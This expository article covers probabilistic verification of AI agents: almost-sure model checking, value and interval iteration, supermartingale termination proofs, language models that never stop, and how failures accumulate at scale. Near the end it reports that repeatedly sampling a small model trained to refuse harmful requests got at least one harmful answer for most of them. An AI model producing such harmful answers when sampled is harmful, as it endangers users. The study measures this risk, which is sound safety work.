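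Since the exact probabilities don't matter, the check can replace chance with two players, a friend who always picks the most helpful outcome and an opponent who picks the least helpful. An event is almost sure if, however the opponent picks the outcomes, the friend could take over at any point before the event and still bring it about. With the "broken" state, the opponent can move the retry agent to a state from which the friend cannot get it to "done". Without that state, the opponent can only keep the agent at "trying", from which the friend can get it to "done" in one attempt. McIver and Morgan show that neither player is enough alone. A friend alone would get the agent to "done" even when the "broken" state exists, so the check would pass an agent that can fail. An opponent alone would keep the agent at "trying" for ever even when "broken" does not exist, so the check would fail an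 agent that succeeds almost surely.

The result depends on the probabilities not shrinking towards zero. McIver and Morgan give the example of a process that stops at step $n$ with probability $1/n^2$. If it starts at step 2, the probability that it ever stops is only 1/2, although stopping remains possible at every step. Modelling an agent whose chance of success fell this way with each retry would require a counter, and therefore infinitely many states.

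### Adding a scheduler

Suppose a server either processes the agent's request or postpones it before each attempt. Processing leads to the three outcomes described above, and postponing leaves the agent at "trying". The agent's designer does not control the server, so the server acts as a scheduler. Checking bottom components is no longer enough, because which states a run can leave now depends on the scheduler's choices.

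End components take their place. An end component is a set of states together with one or more permitted moves in each, such that:

- no random outcome of a permitted move leads outside the set;
- every state in the set can reach every other by permitted moves.

A scheduler can keep a run inside an end component forever and make it visit every state in it infinitely often. Conversely, under any scheduler, the states and moves that recur infinitely often almost surely form an end component. The program therefore satisfies its specification almost surely under every scheduler if and only if the product has no reachable end component that violates the acceptance condition.

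Haddad and Monmege (2016), in *Interval Iteration Algorithm for MDPs and IMDPs*, give an algorithm for finding the largest end components. It deletes every move that could lead outside the current set of states, splits what is left into strongly connected components, and repeats on each piece until nothing changes. For the retry agent, the first split produces three single states. At "trying", the algorithm then deletes the move "process", which can lead to "done" or "broken", and keeps "postpone". So "trying" with the move "postpone" is an end component, and no run that stays there succeeds. Even if the engineer has removed "broken", the server can postpone for ever, so the agent's worst-case probability of success is zero. In larger programs, testing only the largest components is not enough, because a scheduler may confine a run to a smaller one inside them.

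Suppose instead that there is no server and that the designer chooses between two tools for the agent. The first has the probabilities used so far. The second succeeds with probability 0.5 but never breaks anything. An agent that always uses the second tool succeeds almost surely, although it needs two attempts on average. If an opponent chose the tool, it would always choose the first, and the agent would succeed with probability 0.9989.

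### What the check costs

Courcoubetis and Yannakakis determined how the computation needed for the almost-sure check grows with the size of the program and of its specification in linear temporal logic. The first row of the table gives the computation needed for ordinary model checking, which tests every run of a program without randomness.

| Check | Time, by size of program | Time, by size of specification | Complexity |
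|---|---|---|---|
| Every run, no randomness | linear | exponential | PSPACE-complete |
| Almost every run, no scheduler | linear | exponential | PSPACE-complete |
| Almost every run, under every scheduler | quadratic | doubly exponential | complete for double exponential time |

A PSPACE-complete problem is among the hardest that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input. Randomness alone therefore does not move the problem to a harder class. The problem becomes harder when a program combines randomness with a scheduler, and no algorithm can avoid this, because a problem complete for double exponential time has instances that require that much time.

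The automaton procedure may need a deterministic automaton doubly exponential in the size of the formula. For programs without a scheduler, Courcoubetis and Yannakakis get better bounds by removing the temporal operators from the formula one at a time, starting with the innermost. To remove "eventually done", they split "trying" into one copy for runs that will succeed and another for runs that will not. The retry agent starts in the first copy with probability 0.9989. In either copy, it tries again with probability 0.099. With probability 0.901, it moves to "done" from the first copy or to "broken" from the second. "Eventually done" is now a label on states, and the algorithm can go on to the next operator. Each removal at most doubles the graph, so removing five operators enlarges it by a factor of at most 32. The almost-sure check needs only the graph. The same method computes the exact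 probability that the formula holds, in time polynomial in the size of the program.

The best previous bound for the full logic was triply exponential. *Probabilistic Verification by Tableaux* (Pnueli and Zuck, 1986) gave a singly exponential algorithm for a restricted logic. That logic can express everything the full one can, but Courcoubetis and Yannakakis point out that the known translations into it could make a formula grow faster than any tower of exponentials of fixed height.

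Specifications are usually short and programs large, so in practice the obstacle tends to be the number of program states, which multiplies with every added process. Lassaigne and Peyronnet (2008), in *Probabilistic verification and approximation*, report that memory often limited the model checker PRISM to small cases, such as 25 dining philosophers. A language model has far too many states for such a tool, so an engineer has to check a simplified model of an agent, like the three-state chain. The verdict then depends on the model having every transition that the agent has, which is hard to ensure if the engineer built the model from the agent's logs.

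### Fairness in place of probability

Many programs make choices without assigned probabilities. Engineers often handle these with a fairness assumption, which excludes runs where some option is repeatedly available but never taken. For the retry agent, this might mean assuming that it does not attempt the task infinitely often without ever succeeding. If there is no "broken" state and the server never postpones, the agent succeeds on every run that meets this assumption.

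Varacca and Völzer (2006), in *Temporal logics and model checking for fairly correct systems*, call a system "fairly correct" if it satisfies its specification under some fairness assumption. They require the assumption to hold on a set of runs that is large in the topological sense, which depends on which runs are close to each other. Two runs are close if they agree for a long time before they differ. Without this requirement, a designer could assume anything, including that the agent succeeds, and the definition would be empty.

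A game between two players defines "large". The first player writes down a finite beginning of a run, the second player extends it by finitely many steps, and they keep taking turns extending it forever. Both may use any transition the program has. A set of runs is large if the second player can always force the resulting run to belong to it. Without a "broken" state, the set of successful runs is large, because the second player can add a success after any number of failed attempts. With a "broken" state, the first player can start with "trying, broken", and the second player can then never add a success. So the agent is fairly correct without the "broken" state but not with it, and the same is true of almost-sure success.

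Varacca and Völzer prove that this agreement is general. If the system has finitely many states, an automaton can express the specification, and all transition probabilities stay above some fixed positive number, then the set of satisfying runs is large if and only if it has probability one. The probabilities may change during a run, as long as they stay above that number. This strengthens the case for the almost-sure criterion on finite programs, because a user who doubts that a program's random numbers are really random can still rely on the verdict if the numbers are fair in the required sense.

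All three conditions matter. If a program tosses a fair coin forever, the law of large numbers implies that the proportion of heads tends to one half with probability one. But the set of runs that satisfy this specification is not large, because at each turn the first player can write enough heads to raise the proportion above 0.9. A finite automaton cannot express the specification, since it would have to keep an unbounded count. If the program has infinitely many states, the two notions can differ even for specifications as simple as termination.

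Fair correctness is also weaker than correctness under every scheduler, because it assumes that every choice is made fairly, including the scheduler's. If the server can postpone requests and "broken" does not exist, the agent is fairly correct, since the second player can always choose to process the request, but it does not succeed almost surely under a hostile server. This is why Varacca and Völzer can show that checking fair correctness is no more complex than ordinary model checking, even for concurrent programs. The easier check may well be enough if the scheduler is an operating system that takes processes in turn, but not if an attacker controls the scheduler, because the attacker will not make fair choices.

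### Writing and computing thresholds

When almost-sure satisfaction fails, as it does for the agent that can break the system, the designer needs a number. The usual notation for thresholds is probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which Lassaigne and Peyronnet credit to Hansson and Jonsson. It attaches a probability bound to a temporal formula:

- $P_{\geq 0.998}[\text{eventually done}]$ holds at "trying", where the probability of success is about 0.9989.
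- $P_{\geq 0.999}[\text{eventually done}]$ does not hold there.
- $P_{\geq 0.99}[\text{done within 2 steps}]$ does not hold either, because two attempts succeed with probability 0.9891. With three steps it does hold.

The formulas can be nested. For example, $P_{\geq 0.99}[\text{next } P_{\geq 0.998}[\text{eventually done}]]$ means that, with probability at least 0.99, the next state is one from which the agent eventually reaches "done" with probability at least 0.998. A model checker works from the inside out, as *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2021) describes. It first finds the states where the inner formula holds, here "trying" and "done", and then checks whether the next state is one of them with probability at least 0.99. From "trying" that probability is 0.999, so the nested formula holds there.

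For a Markov chain, the probabilities come from a system of linear equations with one unknown per state. The equation for $q$ at the start of the section is an example. The equation for "broken" only sets its value equal to itself, so any number would solve it. The model checker therefore first searches the graph for states from which success has probability zero or one and fixes their values. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis prove that the remaining equations then have exactly one solution. With a scheduler, each state takes the minimum over the available moves for the worst case, or the maximum for the best case.

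PRISM and Storm are two widely used tools for these calculations. The user of PRISM writes a model in PRISM's own language and the property in temporal logic, and PRISM analyses the property automatically. It can also restrict the schedulers of a Markov decision process to fair ones.

A failed threshold is harder to explain to a user than a failed sure check, for which one bad run is enough. To refute $P_{\geq 0.999}[\text{eventually done}]$, a tool must show bad runs with a total probability above 0.001. The run that breaks the system at the first attempt has probability exactly 0.001, which is not enough. The run that breaks it at the second attempt adds 0.000099, so the two together refute the threshold. For large programs, the list of runs can be very long. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) instead looks for a small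 part of the program that settles the question.

### When value iteration stops too early

With a scheduler, linear programming can compute the exact probabilities in polynomial time, but Haddad and Monmege say it does not seem to scale to large systems. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021) reports that tools most often use value iteration instead. This starts with 1 for the target and 0 for all other states, then repeatedly recalculates each state's value from the values of its successors. For "trying", the successive values are 0.9, 0.9891, 0.9979, 0.9988 and so on. After $n$ steps the value is the probability of success within $n$ attempts, so it approaches the true answer from below.

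It is hard to know when to stop value iteration. PRISM's *Solution methods and options* states that the tool by default stops when no value changes by more than a relative $10^{-6}$ between steps. That works well for the retry agent, whose error shrinks about tenfold per step. But the change can also be small because the calculation is converging slowly. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability $9 \times 10^{-7}$, breaks the system with probability $10^{-9}$, and otherwise leads to a retry. Success is still 900 times as likely as breaking, so the true answer is 0.9989. The first step of value iteration raises the value from 0 to 0.0000009. A tool that stops when the absolute change is below $10^{-6}$ would stop there and report that the agent almost never succeeds. A tool that uses a relative test would stop after about 700,000 steps, at about 0.47. PRISM would reach its default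 limit of 10,000 steps first and give an error message instead of a wrong number.

Model checkers have returned wrong probabilities in practice. In *Ensuring the Reliability of Your Model Checker*, Baier, Klein and colleagues tested a Markov decision process with 41 states for which the correct probability was 0.5. PRISM returned about 0.1943 and MRMC returned 0. They also found inaccuracies on standard benchmarks. In *Optimistic Value Iteration*, Hartmanns and Kaminski (2019) write that the stopping tolerance has in general "no formal relation whatsoever" to the final error, though they add that value iteration converges fast enough on most case studies. Accuracy in most cases is not enough for a user who needs to know whether a failure probability is below one in a million.

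Haddad and Monmege's remedy, interval iteration, runs a second calculation that starts from 1 and decreases. The true probability always lies between the two values, so the tool can stop when they are close enough. For the original retry agent, the upper value is 0.999 after one step and 0.998901 after two, so two steps are enough to show that the true probability is below the threshold of 0.999. The slow version of the agent would need about 15 million steps to bring the values within $10^{-6}$ of each other, but the tool would not report a wrong answer in the meantime. PRISM offers interval iteration as an option.

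End components can keep the upper value from falling. Suppose the server may postpone requests, and the user wants to know the agent's highest possible probability of success. The upper value at "trying" starts at 1. Postponing leads back to "trying", so that move also has the value 1 and the maximum stays at 1, although the true probability is 0.9989. Haddad and Monmege therefore merge each such component into a single state before the calculation and drop the moves that stay inside it.

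An upper bound is much easier to check than to find. Suppose we guess that the original agent succeeds with probability at most 0.9989. Substituting this into the right-hand side of the equation gives $0.9 + 0.099 \times 0.9989 = 0.9988911$, which is lower than the guess. Value iteration started from zero can therefore never rise above 0.9989, so the guess is an upper bound. Hartmanns and Kaminski use this test to confirm upper bounds they guess from the result of ordinary value iteration.

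Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, turn such tests into certificates that a separate program can check. The certificates are meant to guard against unsound algorithms, programming bugs and rounding errors in the model checker. A certificate for a lower bound must also show that every state with a positive bound has a path to the target. Without this condition, one could claim that both "trying" and "broken" lead to success with probability 1. All the equations would hold, since $0.9 + 0.099 + 0.001 = 1$, but the claim is false because "broken" has no path to the target. They proved the method sound in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, added certificates to Storm, and used them to certify the reference results of a standard benchmark set. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in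 Markov Decision Processes* extends certification to specifications that need an automaton, by including proofs of which end components satisfy them.

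## Proving probability one when the states are infinite

A program with a counter that can grow without limit has infinitely many states, and the graph of its possible transitions is no longer enough to determine whether it stops with probability one. For example, an agent might work through a list of tasks and stop when the list is empty. At each step it either finishes a task, which shortens the list by one, or finds that another task has to be done first, which lengthens the list by one. If the two outcomes have fixed probabilities, the length of the list is a random walk that stops at zero.

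Let $d$ be the probability of a step down and $u = 1-d$ the probability of a step up. Let $q$ be the probability that the walk ever gets one level below its present height. It gets there at once with probability $d$. Otherwise it is one level higher and has two levels to descend, so

$$q = d + u\,q^2.$$

The solutions are $1$ and $d/u$. The smaller one is correct, because value iteration starts from zero and never exceeds any solution. The walk reaches zero from height $n$ with probability $q^n$. If the expected number of steps $t$ to get one level lower is finite, the same reasoning gives $t = 1 + 2ut$.

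| Walk | Step down | Step up | Chance of stopping from height one | Expected steps from height one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downward | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1 | 2 |
| Fair | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | infinite |
| Upward | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 | infinite, since half the runs never stop |

From height $n$, the downward walk takes $2n$ steps on average. For the fair walk, the equation becomes $t = 1 + t$, which has no finite solution. *Positive Almost-Sure Termination* (Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana, 2023) traces this result to George Pólya and uses the fair walk to distinguish stopping with probability one from stopping in finite expected time.

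A typical run can be short even when the average run length is infinite. From height one, half the runs of the fair walk stop after a single step. But about 8 percent are still going after 100 steps, 0.8 percent after 10,000 and 0.08 percent after a million, so cutting the number of unfinished runs tenfold takes a hundred times as many steps. For the downward walk, fewer than one run in a million is still going after 100 steps.

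### When the exact probabilities matter

All three walks have the same states and the same possible transitions, so the almost-sure check for finite programs, which ignores the size of the probabilities, gives the same answer for all three. The fair walk is on the boundary between walks that stop with probability one and walks that don't. If the probability of a step up is 0.501 instead of 0.5, the walk stops with probability 0.996 from height one, but only about 0.02 from height 1,000. An engineer who has estimated the step probability from logs could easily miss the difference between 0.5 and 0.501.

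Agents that delegate work can have the same problem. *A New Proof Rule for Almost-Sure Termination* (McIver, Morgan and colleagues, 2017) describes a procedure that finishes with probability 1/2 and otherwise calls itself either once or twice, whichever a scheduler chooses. It finishes almost surely. If the scheduler can choose between two and three calls, the worst-case probability of finishing drops to $(\sqrt5-1)/2$, about 0.618. An agent that solves half its tasks and hands the rest to three copies of itself would therefore fail to finish about 38 percent of the time.

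Real computers have finite memory, so suppose the agent's list can hold at most 100 tasks, and the upward walk stays where it is when a step would exceed that limit. The program now has finitely many states and stops almost surely, but from height one it takes $3(2^{100}-1)$ steps on average, about $4 \times 10^{30}$. The infinite model, in which half the runs never stop, better describes what a user would see.

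Fairness can't replace the exact probabilities either, because a program can be fairly correct and still fail on almost every run. Suppose the upward walk steps back up to one whenever it reaches zero, instead of stopping, and the specification is that it returns to zero infinitely often. In the game that Varacca and Völzer use to define fair correctness, the second player can always add enough steps down to reach zero, so the set of satisfying runs is large and the program is fairly correct. But each time the walk leaves zero, it returns with probability only 1/2. It therefore returns at least $k$ times with probability $(1/2)^k$, and infinitely often with probability zero. A small automaton can express this specification, and every random choice has probability at least 1/3, so the two criteria differ here because there are infinitely many states.

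### Ranking supermartingales

To prove that an ordinary loop stops, a programmer looks for a variant, which is a whole number that falls at every step and cannot go below zero. The corresponding tool for random programs is a ranking supermartingale. A supermartingale is a quantity that never rises on average, so its expected value after the next step is at most its present value. A ranking supermartingale has to fall on average. It is a function $V$ from states to non-negative numbers, together with a fixed $\varepsilon > 0$, such that in every state where the program is still running

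$$\text{expected next value of } V \;\leq\; V - \varepsilon.$$

If there is a scheduler, this must hold for each of its possible moves. A program with such a function stops almost surely, and from a state $s$ it takes at most $V(s)/\varepsilon$ steps on average. This is because each step lowers the expected value of $V$ by at least $\varepsilon$ times the probability that the program is still running. Since $V$ is never negative, the total decrease cannot exceed $V(s)$. The probabilities of still running after $0, 1, 2, \ldots$ steps therefore add up to at most $V(s)/\varepsilon$, and that sum is the expected running time.

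For the downward walk, let $V$ be the height $x$. Its expected next value is

$$\tfrac34(x-1) + \tfrac14(x+1) = x - \tfrac12,$$

so $\varepsilon = 1/2$ and the expected time is at most $2x$, which is the exact answer. For the fair walk, the expected next height is just $x$. A cleverer function would not help, because any ranking supermartingale would prove that the expected time is finite, and it is not.

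Ferrer Fioriti and Hermanns (2015), in *Probabilistic Termination*, built a proof framework on these functions for programs with real-valued variables. They showed that it is sound (every claim it proves is true) and complete for a certain class of programs (every almost surely terminating program in the class has a proof). McIver and colleagues describe that class as the programs with finite expected running time.

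A scheduler makes this harder. Suppose a job takes one step, but a scheduler may first enlarge it any number of times. Each enlargement quadruples the work and has a 1/2 chance of cancelling the job. After $n$ enlargements the job survives with probability $2^{-n}$ and takes $4^n$ steps, which adds $2^n$ to the expected time. The expected time is finite for every $n$, and if the scheduler keeps enlarging the job forever, the job is soon cancelled. But $V$ at the start would have to be at least of the order of $2^n$ for every $n$, and no number is that large. The example simplifies Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana's game between Hercules and a many-headed Hydra. They prove that a complete rule for finite expected time under every scheduler needs infinite ordinals, which extend counting beyond the whole numbers.

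### Proofs without a finite expected time

McIver and colleagues gave a rule that works for the fair walk. It again uses a non-negative function $V$ that is positive while the program runs, but with two different conditions:

- $V$ never rises on average.
- From any state with value $v$, the next step lowers $V$ by at least $d(v)$ with probability at least $p(v)$. Both $d$ and $p$ are positive for every positive $v$, and neither increases as $v$ grows.

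The proof starts with a threshold $H$ for $V$. While $V$ stays below $H$, each step has a probability of at least $p(H)$ of lowering $V$ by at least $d(H)$. Enough of these decreases in a row would end the program, and the probability of such a sequence is always at least some fixed positive number, so almost surely either the program stops or $V$ reaches $H$. If $V$ starts at $V_0$, it reaches $H$ with probability at most $V_0/H$, since otherwise its average would have risen above $V_0$. The program therefore stops with probability at least $1 - V_0/H$. This holds however large $H$ is, so the probability is one.

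For the fair walk, $V$ is the height, $d$ is 1 and $p$ is 1/2. For the upward walk, the height does not qualify as $V$ because it rises by 1/3 per step on average.

The rule also covers programs whose chance of stopping shrinks towards zero. Suppose an agent retries a task, but its failed attempts clutter its context, so that attempt $n$ succeeds with probability only $1/(n+1)$. The first $n$ attempts all fail with probability

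$$\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac23 \cdot \tfrac34 \cdots \tfrac{n}{n+1} = \tfrac{1}{n+1},$$

which goes to zero, so the agent succeeds almost surely. McIver and colleagues prove this for an equivalent loop by taking $V$ to be the number of the current attempt, and zero after success. The average of $V$ does not change, because a failure raises it from $n$ to $n+1$ with probability $n/(n+1)$. If attempt $n$ instead succeeds with probability $1/(n+1)^2$, as in McIver and Morgan's example of a process that may never stop, the agent never succeeds in half of all runs. The two agents are hard to tell apart in practice, since both succeed so rarely after the first few attempts.

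For some years nobody knew whether the rule could prove every case of almost-sure termination, and some researchers conjectured that it could not. Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana (2024), in *Sound and Complete Proof Rules for Probabilistic Termination*, proved that it can, for programs that choose among finitely many options at each step. They also gave a complete rule of their own that is often easier to use. It separates two jobs that McIver and colleagues give to one function:

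- A supermartingale $V$ measures how unlikely the program is to get to a state. It is zero at the end and never rises on average.
- A whole number $U$ measures the distance to the end. It must fall at every step that involves no chance. Among states where $V$ is at most $r$, it must also stay below some bound and fall at each random step with at least some fixed probability. The bound and the probability may depend on $r$.

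The completeness proof constructs $V$ for an arbitrary program that stops almost surely. It lists the program's reachable states in any order. From a given state, the probability of reaching a state beyond position $n$ in the list goes to zero as $n$ grows, because the program very probably stops within some number of steps $k$ and can reach only finitely many states in $k$ steps. The proof can therefore choose positions $n_1, n_2, n_3, \ldots$ so far apart that, from any of the first $j$ states, the probability of getting beyond $n_j$ is at most $2^{-j}$. $V$ is the sum of these probabilities over all $j$. The sum is finite because its terms are eventually at most $2^{-j}$. It never rises on average, because each term is the probability of a future event. It exceeds any given $r$ for all but finitely many states, so $U$ is bounded wherever $V$ is at most $r$.

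One of their examples shows why the separation is useful. A program sets $x$ to 2 and tosses a fair coin. On heads it replaces $x$ by $2^x$ and tosses again, and on tails it counts down from $x$ to zero and stops. $U$ can be roughly the value of $x$, while $V$ only has to count the heads. A single function doing both jobs could at most double with each head, while the countdown grows exponentially, so the function would have to fall by minute amounts during the countdown.

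This program also shows that an almost-sure guarantee may be of little use to a user. After one, two and three heads, $x$ is 4, 16 and 65,536. After four heads it is $2^{65536}$, a number with 19,729 digits. The program stops with probability one, but in one run out of 16 it has to count down from at least that number, which no computer will ever finish.

The two-dimensional walk is a harder case. A walker on an infinite grid moves north, south, east or west with equal probability and stops at the origin. It stops almost surely, but McIver and colleagues could not find an explicit function to prove it. Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana propose $V = \sqrt{\ln(1+r)}$, where $r$ is the straight-line distance from the origin, and let $U$ be the number of steps to the origin by the shortest route. They state that $V$ never rises on average, but it does at the point $(1,1)$, where $V$ is about 0.939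 and the average over the four neighbouring points is about 0.958. The proof can be repaired because $V$ falls on average far from the origin, so the walker almost surely keeps returning to some finite region around the origin. On each visit it has at least a fixed chance of going straight to the origin, so it almost surely gets there.

Similar functions give thresholds when a program does not stop almost surely. If a non-negative function never rises on average and is at least 1 where the program stops, its value at the start is an upper bound on the probability of stopping. For the upward walk, $(1/2)^x$ is such a function, since

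$$\tfrac23\left(\tfrac12\right)^{x+1} + \tfrac13\left(\tfrac12\right)^{x-1} = \left(\tfrac12\right)^x,$$

and at height one it gives the exact answer, 1/2. For a lower bound, one can look for a set of states that the program leaves with probability at most $p$ and inside which it almost surely stops if it does not leave. It then stops with probability at least $1-p$. With heights below ten as the set, this proves that the upward walk stops from height one with probability at least 0.4995. No single set proves 1/2, because a set with a ceiling always loses a few runs that would have come back down, and without a ceiling half the runs neither stop nor leave. Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana's complete rule for lower bounds therefore allows a different set for each degree of precision.

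### Certificates for temporal specifications

*Stochastic Omega-Regular Verification and Control with Supermartingales* (Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, 2024) extends the method from stopping, which is one liveness property, to everything that linear temporal logic can express. As with finite programs, one first combines the program with an automaton for the specification. The acceptance condition consists of pairs $(A, B)$ of sets of states. For each pair, a run that visits $A$ infinitely often must also visit $B$ infinitely often. To certify a pair, one finds a non-negative function that falls on average by at least a fixed amount in $A$, may rise by a limited amount in $B$, and never rises on average anywhere else. If a run visits $B$ only finitely often, the rises are limited in total, so the falls must be too, and the run almost surely visits $A$ only finitely often.

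Suppose the agent with the task list receives a new task whenever its list is empty, and otherwise follows the downward walk. Let $A$ be the set of states where the list is non-empty, and let $B$ contain only the state where it is empty. The list's length falls by 1/2 on average in $A$ and rises by 1 in $B$, so the length is a certificate that the agent almost surely clears its list infinitely often.

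If the agent follows the fair walk instead, it also clears its list infinitely often, but no certificate of this kind exists, because it would imply a finite expected time between clearances. *A Hierarchy of Supermartingales for ω-Regular Verification* (2025) introduces stronger certificates to close this gap. The most powerful ones assign each state a distribution instead of a single number, and the paper proves that they exist for every Markov chain that satisfies its specification almost surely. In *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates*, Abate and Ichtchenko (2026) show more generally how to turn any complete rule for almost-sure termination into a complete rule for temporal specifications. They too claim to give the first complete certificates, for chains with countably many states. The two claims may be compatible if Abate and Ichtchenko count only certificates that assign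 ordinary numbers.

*Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* (2025) and *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (2025) bound the probability that a specification holds instead of proving that it is one, and each claims to be the first to do so for this whole class of specifications. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) connects the method with control. It uses value functions, which measure how good each state is for a policy, as certificates that the policy almost surely meets its specification.

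Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana's construction requires listing a program's states one by one. This is impossible for programs that draw values from a continuum, so they need different proofs. *Formal Reasoning about Performance Models* (2026) gives a sound and complete rule for such programs. The rule also combines a supermartingale with a measure of distance to prove that a process reaches its goal almost surely.

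### Limits on automation

A complete rule guarantees that a proof exists, but not that a computer can find it. Kaminski and Katoen (2015), in *On the Hardness of Almost-Sure Termination*, measured the difficulty by how many times a question alternates between "there is" and "for every". Whether an ordinary program halts on a given input needs only one "there is", since the program halts if there is a number of steps after which it has stopped. A computer can confirm that a program halts by running it, but cannot always confirm that it never will. Almost-sure termination needs a "for every" followed by a "there is", since for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there must be a number of steps $k$ such that the program stops within $k$ steps with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$.

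| Question about a randomised program without a scheduler | Pattern | Exact class |
|---|---|---|
| Does it stop almost surely on a given input? | for every, there is | $\Pi^0_2$-complete |
| Does it stop almost surely on every input? | for every, there is | $\Pi^0_2$-complete |
| Is its expected time finite on a given input? | there is, for every | $\Sigma^0_2$-complete |
| Is its expected time finite on every input? | for every, there is, for every | $\Pi^0_3$-complete |

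"Complete" has the same sense here as in "PSPACE-complete", so reformulating these questions cannot make them easier. Deciding almost-sure termination on one input is exactly as hard as deciding whether an ordinary program halts on all inputs. No algorithm can confirm either every yes answer or every no answer. The problem would remain undecidable even with a device that could always tell whether a program halts on a given input. Kaminski and Katoen later extended their analysis with Christoph Matheja in *On the Hardness of Analyzing Probabilistic Programs*, which, according to RWTH Aachen, also covers questions such as whether the covariance of two variables equals a given constant.

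Almost-sure termination stays in the same class when a scheduler chooses among finitely many moves. But Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana (2023) show that finite expected time under every scheduler becomes $\Pi^1_1$-complete, so no formula with a fixed number of alternating quantifiers over the natural numbers can express it. This stronger and more useful property is therefore much harder to prove in general.

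Every sound tool will therefore fail on some programs that stop almost surely. Tools usually search for a function of a fixed shape. Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, for instance, search for polynomials, and their algorithm is complete only when the certificate and the control policy are both polynomial. If a tool finds no suitable function, the program may still be correct.

If a program without a scheduler stops with probability above a threshold such as 0.999, a computer can eventually prove it by following every sequence of tosses up to length $k$, adding up the probabilities of the runs that have stopped, and repeating this for larger and larger $k$. This calculation can prove that the probability is exactly one only if the program stops on every run within some fixed number of steps.

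### Language models that do not stop

A language model ends its output by drawing a special end-of-text token. Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022), in *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models*, call a model tight if it does so with probability one. Let $e_t$ be the probability that the text ends at token $t$, given that it has not ended earlier. The text is still going after $n$ tokens with probability

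$$(1-e_1)(1-e_2)\cdots(1-e_n).$$

If none of the $e_t$ equals 1, this goes to zero exactly when the sum $e_1 + e_2 + e_3 + \cdots$ is infinite. So the model can be tight even if the chance of ending shrinks as the text gets longer, provided it shrinks slowly enough. For example, the model is tight with $e_t = 1/(t+1)$, but with $e_t = 1/(t+1)^2$ it writes forever with probability 1/2, like the agent with the cluttered context.

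Du and colleagues prove that many common families of language models are tight, including transformers, the design behind most current models. A model with a finite context window has only finitely many possible contexts, and softmax gives end-of-text a positive probability in each. The smallest of these probabilities is some $\delta > 0$, so every $e_t$ is at least $\delta$ and the sum is infinite. For a transformer without a context limit, the proof uses the fact that attention takes weighted averages of vectors. These averages stay within fixed bounds however long the text gets, and so do the scores the model computes from them, which again keeps the probability of end-of-text above some $\delta > 0$.

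Truncated sampling can break this guarantee by removing end-of-text from the candidates. Suppose a model has started to repeat a phrase, and at every position in the phrase end-of-text has probability 0.03 and one or two other tokens share the remaining 0.97. Sampling from the full distribution ends the text within 100 tokens about 95 percent of the time. Top-p sampling with $p = 0.95$ drops end-of-text at every position, so if the remaining tokens only continue the repetition, the text never ends. The model gets into such a loop after finitely many draws, so endless output has positive probability.

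*Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* (2020) proves that truncation can have this effect in recurrent models, an older design that reads text one token at a time, and shows it happening in a text-completion experiment. The paper's two remedies both prevented endless output in the experiment without making the text worse. One always keeps end-of-text among the candidates, and the other changes the model so that the probability of ending rises towards one as the text grows.

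Loops have since become a problem for reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. According to *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025), repetition had become less severe as models grew and their training data improved, but severe looping returned with reasoning models. The paper suggests that their training data encourages looping, because chains of reasoning include cyclic moves such as going back to recheck a step. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) found severe repetition in most of the reasoning models it tested, both open and closed. Some repeated numbers and others repeated whole statements. The models usually repeated ideas before they repeated exact words, and the paper predicts some loops early from the models' internal states.

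These findings are consistent with the theorem about transformers, because a tight model can still get stuck for longer than anyone will wait. If the probability of end-of-text inside a loop is $10^{-9}$ per token and the model has no other way out, it writes a billion more tokens on average before it stops. Tightness guarantees only that some positive $\delta$ exists, and $\delta$ may be too small to matter, so an operator cannot use tightness to decide how many tokens to allow.

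## Setting a failure threshold and a time limit

A failure rate that is negligible for one action may be far too high for a service that takes millions. Suppose that each of an agent's actions fails with probability one in a million, independently of the rest. Over a million actions, the expected number of failures is exactly 1, but the probability of at least one failure is only

$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{10^6} \approx 1-e^{-1} \approx 0.63.$$

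The two figures differ because some of these batches of a million actions contain more than one failure. About 37 percent of the batches contain no failures, 37 percent contain one, and 26 percent contain two or more.

It is easy to mix the two up. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, rightly point out that a million queries a day, each with at least a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, produce at least one harmful answer a day on average. But the formula they give for this is $1-(1-\varepsilon)^n \approx n\varepsilon = 1$, whose left-hand side is the probability of at least one harmful answer. Read literally, it would make a harmful answer certain every day. The approximation is good only while $n\varepsilon$ is well below one:

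| Actions, each failing with probability $10^{-6}$ | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 3,000,000 | 3 | 95% |
| 10,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

The expected number of failures is the more useful figure if the service continues after a failure and each failure costs about the same, as with wrongly paid refunds. If a single failure would be a disaster, the designer needs the probability of at least one.

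Angell and colleagues also show how failures accumulate in real models. They put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small model trained to refuse them. When the model always picked its most probable token, it answered 1.6 percent of the requests harmfully. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74 percent of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

### Operation without end

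Suppose a service has no planned end, and let $h_t$ be its hazard at step $t$, the probability that it fails at that step given that it has not failed earlier. If every hazard is below one, the service has a positive chance of never failing exactly when the hazards have a finite sum. This adapts Du and colleagues' condition for when a language model almost surely ends its text. The steps need not be independent, because each hazard is already conditional on survival up to that step.

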